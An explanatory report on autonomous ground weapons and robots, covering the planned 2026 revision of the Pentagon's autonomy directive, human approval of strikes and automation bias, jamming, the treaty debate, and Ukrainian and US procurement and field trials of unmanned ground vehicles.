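The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons mostly clarified the old policy, according to Kahn's *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The next revision may change more. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September.

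That was about six weeks before the Fort Knox run. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the new version. If the new version was in force by 15 October, some details of the 2023 text no longer applied.

The order came during a wider argument over limits on military AI. The Pentagon had decided to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes how the Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the deadlines.

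Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary that month about the danger of a hasty rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to use their judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also worried about harm to American and allied troops.

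Some supporters of a revision want better definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS proposes to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That might matter in a case like Fort Knox, where a satellite, a scout vehicle, an operator's screen and a rocket all contributed to one attack. A reviewer who looked only at the rocket would find a weapon that goes where a person sends it, and would miss the software that chose what to show that person.

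### Why approval can be a real safeguard

A person can notice things that nobody trained the software to look for. The recognition program may correctly identify a tank, while the operator sees that its crew is surrendering or that children are standing beside it. People also know what has happened that day, such as that a friendly unit has just captured several enemy vehicles.

The best-known case of such a judgment came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning, and a program relying only on the satellite readings would have had no basis for rejecting it.

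Requiring an operator's approval also keeps one software fault from causing repeated attacks. If every vehicle runs the same software and it misidentifies one kind of tractor, the mistake will recur wherever that tractor appears, but an operator who has seen it once can refuse the next attack. If the operator is unsure, falls ill or loses contact, no attack follows, which is safer for anyone there by mistake.

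All this depends on the operator examining the alarms carefully. In the earlier example of 59 alarms, 50 of them false, an operator who examines every alarm and catches nine in ten of the false ones approves 5 mistaken attacks. If the operator examines only half of the alarms and approves the rest without checking, the number rises to about 27.

### When people defer to the machine

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, and it has already led to deaths. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

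Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the effect in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that was usually right about when something needed attention. When the aid failed to report an event, its users noticed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a false report, its users followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were reliable.

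An operator at Fort Knox could make both errors. The operator's approval guards only against attacks on false targets, and an operator who relies on the alerts may stop searching the video for enemies that the software has missed.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes a simulator test in which every airline pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. Two thirds of them later remembered seeing another sign of fire that had not been there. If soldiers misremember in the same way, an operator's honest account of why an attack looked justified may be wrong, and investigators would need a recording of the screen to check it.

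*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to a decision to kill. More than 500 people briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say whether a particular image had been an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire on it. A robot then gave a random opinion, and they could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

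These volunteers were not soldiers, nobody was in danger, and the images disappeared before they answered. Someone with a live picture and time to study it would have more reason to trust their own judgment. The experiment is still a warning about approval under the worst conditions, when the view is brief and poor and the machine's answer seems certain.

Deferring to the software makes sense when it is better than the operator. But those cases are hard to identify, and when the software is nearly always right, the operator gets very little practice at catching its mistakes.

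### Time and the number of vehicles

The time an operator has to decide varies greatly with the task. A dug-in gun may stay put for hours, so a scout that has found one can wait while the operator studies it. An attack drone first detected 400 metres away and flying at 20 metres a second arrives in 20 seconds.

An Army trial at Fort Bragg in August 2026 shows how that pressure can reduce what human approval involves. *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026) describes a turret that tracks drones by sight and sound and has a "human-authorized" weapon. It also reports that a counter-drone truck shot down drones within seconds of locking on. If the truck used the same turret, someone either approved each shot in those few seconds or gave permission before the drones appeared. Both could count as human authorisation, but only the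 first involves a decision about a particular target.

A rough formula from research on robot teams, which Jacob Crandall, Michael Goodrich and colleagues tested in 2005, gives the largest number of vehicles that one person can handle:

$$N=\frac{T_{\text{alone}}}{T_{\text{check}}}+1$$

Here $T_{\text{alone}}$ is how long a vehicle can work before it needs a person, and $T_{\text{check}}$ is how long the person spends on it. If each vehicle raises an alarm after 2 minutes and each alarm takes 40 seconds to check, one operator can manage four vehicles, with no time left for anything else. If a proper check takes 2 minutes, the limit is two vehicles. The formula holds only if the alarms come one after another. In practice, two vehicles may stop at once, and one has to wait, perhaps in view of the enemy.

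An operator who falls behind can catch up by looking less carefully, which makes the vehicles appear to need fewer people. A high ratio of vehicles to operators is therefore poor evidence of efficiency unless the testers also count wrong approvals.

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory studied the operator's workload in *Human–Robot Interaction in the Context of Simulated Route Reconnaissance Missions* (2008). Volunteers searched for targets with a simulated drone, a self-driving ground vehicle or a remotely driven one, and then with all three together. With all three, they found no more targets than with the drone or the self-driving vehicle alone, and they were less likely to finish in time. Steering the remotely driven vehicle took much of their attention. RACER's software removes the need to steer, so four of its vehicles may well be easier to supervise than those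 three.

In another experiment, Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper (2002) had 12 people control one, two or four simulated drones in a search for targets. The operators worked by hand, approved each action the computer proposed, or let the computer act unless they objected. Approving each action gave the best performance overall. This is modest evidence, because the study had only 12 people and a simple simulation, but it counts against the idea that asking for approval must slow everything down.

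At Fort Hood, a combat engineer operated both a RACER vehicle and Overland AI's ULTRA during the training that Connery describes. The article does not make clear whether he ran them at the same time.

### Training, displays and limits

Armies can train operators to expect machines to make mistakes. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people running a simulated industrial plant, Elin Bahner and colleagues exposed some of them to failures of the computer aid during training. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others. The training reduced the danger of following bad advice but did not remove it.

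*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a bit more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off as experience grew. A short course that shows soldiers how well a system works could therefore leave them in the group most likely to over-rely on it.

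Displays can help operators by showing the reasons for a program's advice. Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) had 30 people choose between plans for a team of uncrewed vehicles, with advice from a program that was sometimes wrong. When the screen also showed the program's reasoning and uncertainty, people were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, without taking longer. A target alert might similarly show a close-up of the object, the age of the picture and the next most likely label.

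Another remedy is to have operators record their own judgment before they see the machine's advice. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that wrong advice misled people more when they received it before making a judgment. This order is hard to arrange when the machine's alert is what prompts the operator to look, though the screen could show the picture before the label.

Commanders can also make each decision easier by limiting where and against what the system may be used. In an area without civilians, or with software that reports only armoured vehicles, fewer of the alarms involve objects that nobody should attack. These limits still work when the operator is tired. But a limit on area depends on someone knowing that no civilians are there, and that information may be hours old.

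### What happens when the radio link fails

A weapon that needs its operator's approval to attack cannot attack when it loses contact with the operator, so an enemy can stop it by jamming the link. The link may also weaken before it fails, letting a short text report through but not the video. The operator would then have to refuse the attack or approve it based only on a label and a grid reference.

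An operator's approval can also become outdated if the link drops before the vehicle fires. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a truck moving at 10 km/h, and the vehicle then loses contact. If it fires 30 seconds later, the truck will have travelled more than 80 metres and a bus may have pulled up beside it, but the operator cannot cancel the attack. A sensible design would make each approval expire after a set time and limit it to a small area. The directive similarly requires a weapon to stop or ask again if it cannot finish an attack within the time and place that the operator intended.

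The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that they would not start selecting their own targets if communications failed. The 2023 version dropped this wording. The substance probably survives, because a weapon designed to choose targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode and therefore needs the senior review. But designers can now seek permission for a fallback that the 2012 version prohibited for these weapons.

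Jamming is the strongest military reason to question whether armed robots will continue to need human approval. Armies that have paid for these robots will not want them to become useless when jamming cuts them off from their operators, which is most likely at the start of a battle. The requirement for human approval is therefore least likely to last in the kind of war that European Command has to prepare for.

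### The argument over binding rules

The law of war already applies to every weapon. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and must take precautions. The dispute is over whether weapons that choose their own targets need further rules.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has called since 2021 for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area, duration and situations of use, such as keeping them away from civilians, and it wants humans to supervise them and be able to intervene. It argues that the law places duties on people, and that a commander who does not know what a weapon will strike,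 or when, cannot carry out those duties.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped found, wants a treaty that requires "meaningful human control". It also objects on grounds of dignity, arguing that a machine that kills someone because sensor readings match a pattern has not recognised that a person is there. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a weapon makes a choice that neither its programmers nor its commander could foresee, it is hard to hold anyone fairly responsible for the resulting deaths.

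The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it can hold its fire until it is sure because its own survival matters less. Others answer Sparrow that a commander who uses a weapon with a known error rate is responsible for its errors, as with artillery. That argument is persuasive when testing has established the error rate, but much less so when the system is used in a place unlike any where it was tested.

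The United States has long held that existing law is enough and that good practice matters more than a treaty. It argues that a weapon should be judged by whether it carries out its commander's intentions, and that greater autonomy may sometimes do this more accurately than manual control. Russia, India and Israel have also opposed or resisted binding rules. Governments that expect to build these weapons have an obvious interest in remaining free to do so, but they can fairly argue that a ban is hard to verify, since a few lines of software may determine whether a weapon needs human approval to attack.

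The Fort Knox arrangement would probably be lawful under the ICRC's proposal, because a person selects each target. Campaigners' view of it would depend largely on whether that person had the time and information to refuse.

### What Geneva and Shenzhen left open

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text. The governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, so the timetable is faster than it wanted, but the agreement could still be non-binding. The talks take place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so any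 determined opponent can block or weaken the result.

The United States and China reached a looser understanding that month, when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement from the talks included that agreement, but when Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in their published accounts.

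"Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike, as at Fort Knox, or only that a general switched the weapon on. The two countries have also meant different things by human control. In earlier UN talks, China proposed banning only a narrow class of weapons, and one of the criteria was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Neither government has explained how it would check that the other was keeping its word.

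## What armies are buying and using

In Ukraine, ground robots are already ordinary military equipment. Most carry supplies to the front or bring back the wounded, and a person usually steers them remotely. American forces have bought far fewer and are mostly still comparing prototypes, though theirs are more likely to drive themselves.

### Supply in Ukraine

Ukrainian units log robot missions in DELTA, the military's software for sharing a picture of the battlefield. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives the number of supply and evacuation missions for each month of 2026:

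| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,511 | 7,960 | 9,072 | 11,028 | 14,059 | 16,664 | 19,940 | 25,143 |

The August figure works out at one mission every 1.8 minutes. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026* attributes the numbers to the defence ministry. A government at war has reason to publicise them, and some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. In December 2025 the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported only 2,000 missions in the previous six months, according to eWeek's *Ukraine Plans 25,000 Ground Robots as Battlefield Automation Accelerates*. Use is very unlikely to have jumped from 2,000 missions in half a year to 7,511 in January alone, so the two figures probably measure different things. The rise from January to August is easier to trust because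 every figure comes from one system.

Robots took over this work because drones made the last few kilometres too dangerous for trucks. Soldiers told Kyiv Post that the enemy would spot any truck in the open from the air and hit it with artillery or an explosive drone. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how, without robots, supplies pass from trucks to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Each transfer reduces the load and creates another pattern that Russian drones can detect.

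The 3rd Assault Brigade has its own ground-robot battalion. About 95 per cent of the brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2 per cent are combat. Its robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and were delivering 300 tons a month a year later. The TERMIT, a Ukrainian model, carries up to 300 kilograms, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. With robots of that capacity, moving 300 tons would take at least 1,000 loads a month, or more than 30 a day.

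Estimates for the whole front are less reliable. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) puts the robots' share of front-line logistics at roughly 80 per cent. But Bidochko reports that heavy aerial drones bring almost all the food, ammunition and water to some of the most forward positions, so the share must vary widely by location.

### Evacuation and losses

In March 2026, Ukrainian commanders near Pokrovsk sent a robot to fetch a wounded soldier because they judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The round trip of about 24 kilometres took 12 hours, an average of about 2 km/h. A small explosive drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived.

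Another soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. The Russians destroyed six robots on their way to him, and the seventh brought him back on a 64-kilometre mission. Small Wars Journal puts the price of a ground robot at $10,000 to $30,000, so the six lost robots would have cost $60,000 to $180,000. Bidochko argues that the losses were justifiable because the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly through the same ground.

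The monthly mission totals do not include losses. Bidochko writes that mines, drones, gunfire, broken radio links and bad terrain often destroy the robots, but a loss rate would be much more useful to an army deciding how many to buy.

Robots do some of this evacuation work because better vehicles are scarce. Mukhina (2026), in *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*, reports that Ukraine has 80 per cent fewer armoured medical vehicles than it needs. The company has an interest in saying that armies need both products, but its argument is reasonable. An armoured vehicle can protect a patient from shell fragments and has room for a medic, while a patient on a small open robot may travel alone for hours.

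### Attack, engineering and scouting

For 45 days in the summer of 2025, a Droid TW 12.7 robot armed with a heavy machine gun held a road junction against repeated Russian assaults. Aerial drones sent the positions of enemy soldiers to its remote operator. In another operation that year, the 3rd Assault Brigade sent robots carrying explosives against a Russian dugout. The survivors surrendered as the next robot approached, according to the brigade's account in Defense One.

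In July 2026 an uncrewed boat put an armed robot ashore on Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea. The robot's gun had what Bidochko calls an "AI-assisted targeting system", which could mean software that keeps the gun on a target someone has chosen or software that proposes targets itself. The units involved supplied the accounts of these attacks and had no reason to publicise the failures, so the accounts show that such attacks can work but not how often they do.

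Ukrainian robots also do engineering work, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. Of the tasks given to ground robots, scouting has the least evidence of regular use. At the junction, aerial drones found the enemy and the ground robot fired, whereas at Fort Knox a ground vehicle searched, though it also carried a drone. Drones see further and move faster, so a ground scout is worth using only if it can stay out longer, carry heavier sensors or work in weather that grounds a drone.

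Russia's use of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) rose sharply in the winter of 2025, and its forces are also developing some that can carry and launch explosive drones, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

### How Ukraine buys them

Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 UGVs in the first seven months of 2026. Robot Today's *FUTURE WARFARE* reports that 15,000 were fielded in all of 2025. Griessel (2026) writes in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* that the army may receive 50,000 in 2026. Heavy losses can keep the number of working robots far below the number ordered or delivered.

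More than 280 Ukrainian companies build ground robots, according to eWeek, and the government has signed 19 contracts worth about $250 million. This many companies can try out many designs quickly, but Griessel points out that without common standards, the robots are hard to operate in large numbers. A unit with three models may need three kinds of battery, three sets of spare parts and three control stations.

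In August 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry began to deal with this by issuing its own specifications for supply and attack robots. Mukhina (2026), in *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications*, reports that no maker may win more than half of the order in any class. The cap keeps several factories in business in case Russia bombs one, but it means that soldiers will still have to maintain more than one model.

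### Cheap machines and complicated ones

In *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, Croxton (2026) contrasts Ukraine's expendable robots with more complicated American ones. The drone analyst Samuel Bendett told Defense One that Ukraine and Russia both want inexpensive robots that they can easily replace. Many of their robots use commercial parts and remote control, while American programmes put more emphasis on autonomy.

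The case for cheap robots rests on the cost of each delivery. If a robot costs $C$ and the enemy destroys it on a fraction $q$ of its trips, the average loss per trip is

$$L=Cq$$

If a $20,000 robot carries 200 kilograms and is lost on one trip in ten, each trip costs $2,000 in lost robots, or $10 per kilogram. The US Marine Corps and the Army's 75th Ranger Regiment are spending nearly $25 million on more than a dozen IBEX vehicles from Overland AI, or about $1.9 million each at most, though that may include software, spare parts and training. To match the cheaper robot's $2,000 per trip, an IBEX would have to survive 950 trips on average. If it carried five times the load, it would match the cost per kilogram after 190 trips. Better driving won't enable a vehicle to survive that many trips on a road that explosive drones watch all day.

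Commanders can also take more risks with a cheap robot. According to *Let's Make Innovative Ideas*, an article on the U.S. Army's website, when an enemy destroys a supply robot, its position can serve as a reference point for directing fire. Few commanders would accept losing a $1.9 million vehicle for that benefit.

The arguments for complicated machines include that they need fewer drivers and can keep moving under jamming. Self-driving vehicles may also spend less time in danger. A RACER buggy at its average speed would cover 12 kilometres in 45 minutes. The robot near Pokrovsk took about 6 hours, although it was crossing mined ground under attack.

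The equipment a robot needs also depends on its task. A supply robot needs little more than wheels, a battery and a camera, but a scout must be able to recognise a tank. Scouting equipment costs more, and if the robot is lost, the enemy may capture a good sensor as well as a wrecked vehicle.

The two approaches could be combined if RACER's software can drive cheap vehicles well with a few cameras instead of several lidars. Autonomy could then become cheap enough for vehicles that an army can afford to lose.

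### What the United States has bought

The Defense Department committed more than $115 million to UGV projects in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, according to UNITED24 Media's summary of Croxton's article. At Ukrainian prices, that would buy 3,800 to 11,500 robots. The Pentagon's budget request for that year included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for aircraft and about $210 million for ground vehicles.

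In August 2025 the Army awarded $15.5 million in contracts to Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI to put self-driving software on its Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light, open truck that carries nine soldiers. In the summer of 2026 it chose companies for three more projects:

| Project | Task | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability | Clearing lanes through minefields and obstacles | Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA, Overland AI |
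| Infantry Last Tactical Mile | Supply, casualty evacuation and extending radio networks | American Rheinmetall, Forterra, HDT, Hendrick's Motorsports, Maren-Go, Overland AI |
| Project Sustainment | Supply | AM General, American Rheinmetall, Carnegie Robotics, HDT Robotics, Stratom |

The Army did not disclose the value of the breaching awards when it announced the four companies in July, according to Breaking Defense's *Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program* (2026). Overland AI received two contracts for breaching work in August and September, worth more than $34 million in total. The prototypes range from commercial machines with added autonomy to purpose-built robots (John, 2026, *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability*). Defense Daily's *Army Picks Companies For New Autonomous Logistics, Breaching Prototyping Efforts*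 lists the companies chosen for Project Sustainment.

RACER's research is reaching soldiers through companies such as Overland AI, which Byron Boots co-founded, and Field AI, founded by Ali Agha, who led JPL's RACER team. If the IBEX and breaching deals both fall within the $115 million, Overland AI accounts for about half of it. DARPA-funded research has found buyers, though no service has announced plans to buy the vehicles that ran at Fort Knox. Overland AI's sales are evidence that the armed forces find its product promising, but weaker evidence that it works in combat, because the Army bought prototypes to find out whether it does.

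Mine clearing is a good candidate for early use. The soldiers who do it now work in a known place that the enemy is often watching and shooting at, so using a robot keeps them out of obvious danger. The vehicle also has a short distance to cover and does not have to decide whether anyone is an enemy.

### Armed vehicles and the missing budget line

The Army has cancelled its most ambitious armed ground robot, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, and is starting over, according to Robot Today. The Army had tried out the vehicle at Project Convergence in 2021. Robot Today puts its price at $3 million, the price of 100 to 300 Ukrainian robots. A vehicle that expensive needs escorts and protection, which defeats much of the purpose of sending a machine ahead of soldiers.

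The Marine Corps recently converted an artillery unit into its first battalion for NMESIS, an uncrewed launch vehicle that carries two anti-ship missiles. The missiles can hit targets more than 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) away, far beyond the view of any sensor on the vehicle, so NMESIS depends on others to find its targets. It is more like a driverless artillery piece than a scout.

A prototype becomes a lasting part of the armed forces when it becomes a programme of record, with an approved requirement and its own budget line each year. Nexithon Technologies' *Ground Robots Ran 112,000 Missions This Year* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's book of weapon costs for fiscal 2027 lists no such programme for UGVs. The claim relies on another company's reading of the book, and the book focuses on major weapons, so smaller projects could be funded elsewhere in the budget. But the claim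 is consistent with the 2026 awards, which fund prototypes and postpone the decision on production.

### Trials by soldiers in 2026

In March, soldiers of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment spent 11 days testing companies' UGVs at Grafenwöhr in Germany, on ground similar to NATO's eastern flank. The robots had to detect and defeat an enemy position, deliver supplies, evacuate a casualty and launch drones, according to *2CR Tests Cutting Edge Robotic Tech During xTech|Edge* (Saldivar, 2026). At African Lion 2026, a large exercise run by US Africa Command, soldiers and Marines used two Overland AI ULTRA vehicles to provide covering fire and clear barbed wire, according to *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War* (Forecast International, 2026).

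GroundBreaker 1, the joint demonstration in North Dakota, was meant to bring in more companies. Harper reports that each robot had to perform at least one task from a list that included reconnaissance, supply, bomb disposal and casualty evacuation, but not attack. Service members were to operate the robots in realistic conditions, and the best companies could then propose a prototype contract. The Pentagon also wanted to add UGVs to its online drone marketplace, but that section was still "under development" in August. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any results from GroundBreaker 1, so it is unclear which robots took part, how they performed, or whether any company won a contract.

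The Army used November's live-fire demonstration in Germany to weigh up options for future formations, according to Singsit. Even if a particular robot works, a company with ten of them needs people to repair them, trucks to carry them and room in its radio network, and the Army has to decide which existing soldiers or vehicles the robots would replace.

The US Army plans to test supply-hauling robots in the cold at Camp Ripley in Minnesota (Peck, 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*). Low temperatures drain batteries, and the trials may also show how well the robots cope with snow.

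The new Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to unite the Pentagon's drone efforts. According to Vincent's article for DefenseScoop, an internal memo of 30 November sets a goal for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If the command can set common requirements, it might prevent each service from buying robots that cannot connect to the others' networks, and it might become a customer for technology tested in experiments like the one at Fort Knox, though neither is an announced plan. Defense One warned in October that problems with funding and with allocating troops and units could hold the command back.

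### The British exercise in Kenya

A British exercise came closer to the Fort Knox idea. Szondy (2026), in *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*, reports that two Gereon robots, tracked UGVs from ARX Robotics, served as forward scouts during Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya. The British Army linked such robots directly to its digital targeting network, ASGARD, for the first time. ASGARD also connected to HX-2 explosive drones.

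The vehicles at Fort Knox reported to one operator, whereas a scout on a network like ASGARD can in principle report to anyone with a suitable weapon in range. The British exercise therefore tested how a scout's findings reach the rest of an army, which the Fort Knox accounts barely mention. The Fort Knox test was probably harder for the driving software, though it is unclear how much the Gereons drove themselves in Kenya.

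The claim of a tenfold speed-up is hard to interpret without knowing what the army timed and what it compared the result with. Suppose an attack takes an hour: 40 minutes to find the target, 10 to report it by voice radio, 5 to approve the strike and 5 for the weapon to arrive. A network that cut the reporting time to 1 minute would make that step ten times faster but shorten the whole attack by only 15 per cent. Making the whole attack ten times faster would mean finishing in 6 minutes. If the weapon still took 5 minutes to arrive, the army would have 1 minute to find the target, report it and decide whether to strike.

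The claim is therefore most believable if it covers only reporting, or if the comparison is with a very slow older method. In either case, the network may account for more of the improvement than the robots. A fair test would give human scouts the same network and weapons, then measure how much time the robots saved and count wrong targets. The British government used the same figure in 2025, when it promised to make its army ten times more lethal.

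### From a demonstration to a unit's equipment

The Army plans a series of demonstrations for its breaching and infantry supply projects, followed by trials with a unit in early 2027. The soldiers' opinions will then inform the decision on production, according to *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026). A robot that does well in a short demonstration can still fail at this stage for ordinary reasons.

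Reliability is one of them. If breakdowns happen at random, once every $M$ kilometres on average, the chance that $n$ vehicles all complete a trip of $d$ kilometres is

$$R=e^{-nd/M}$$

If four scout vehicles each drive 12 kilometres out and 12 back, and each breaks down on average once every 240 kilometres, all four will return 67 per cent of the time, even with no enemy. Raising that to 95 per cent would require vehicles that average almost 1,900 kilometres between breakdowns. To be 95 per cent confident of that average, testers would need about 5,600 kilometres of driving without a breakdown. RACER's vehicles covered a total of 396 kilometres in their March 2023 experiment.

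A spare vehicle is a cheaper solution. If the mission needs only three of the four scouts, the less reliable vehicles succeed 95 per cent of the time. This is one of the better arguments for using robots in groups, but it holds only if the other vehicles can take over the missing one's job, which they can't do if it was carrying the team's only rocket.

Breakdowns matter less when soldiers can repair the vehicle themselves. A robot that works for 10 days between faults and takes 1 day to repair is available 91 per cent of the time. If the unit must first wait two weeks for a part, availability drops to 40 per cent. Lidars and shockproof computers are harder to replace near the front than wheels, which gives Ukraine's commercial parts another advantage.

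Jamming hinders scouting more than supply. Autonomous driving solves most of the problem for supply, because ammunition is just as useful if the robot that brings it has been out of contact all the way. A scout has to report, so if it finds a tank while the enemy is jamming its radio, it may have to drive back until it regains contact. Driving three kilometres at 10 mph takes about 11 minutes, and in that time a tank moving at 10 km/h could go almost 2 kilometres. An armed robot that needs approval for each attack also has to wait for contact. The Army therefore has a practical reason to start with supply and mine clearing, whatever its longer-term plans for scouts. Boots told Defense One that autonomous systems should meet the same standard as soldiers, who train to finish missions when cut off from their networks.

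Soldiers need training to use the equipment without the company's engineers. Boots says that soldiers ran Overland AI's system independently for two weeks at Project Convergence in 2025, and Defense and Munitions reports that they also learned to maintain it and fix faults. This is the maker's account of its own product, but it describes the right kind of test. A stronger test would place the vehicles with an ordinary unit for several months, without company staff, and record every breakdown, every rescue and the hours soldiers spent looking after the robots.
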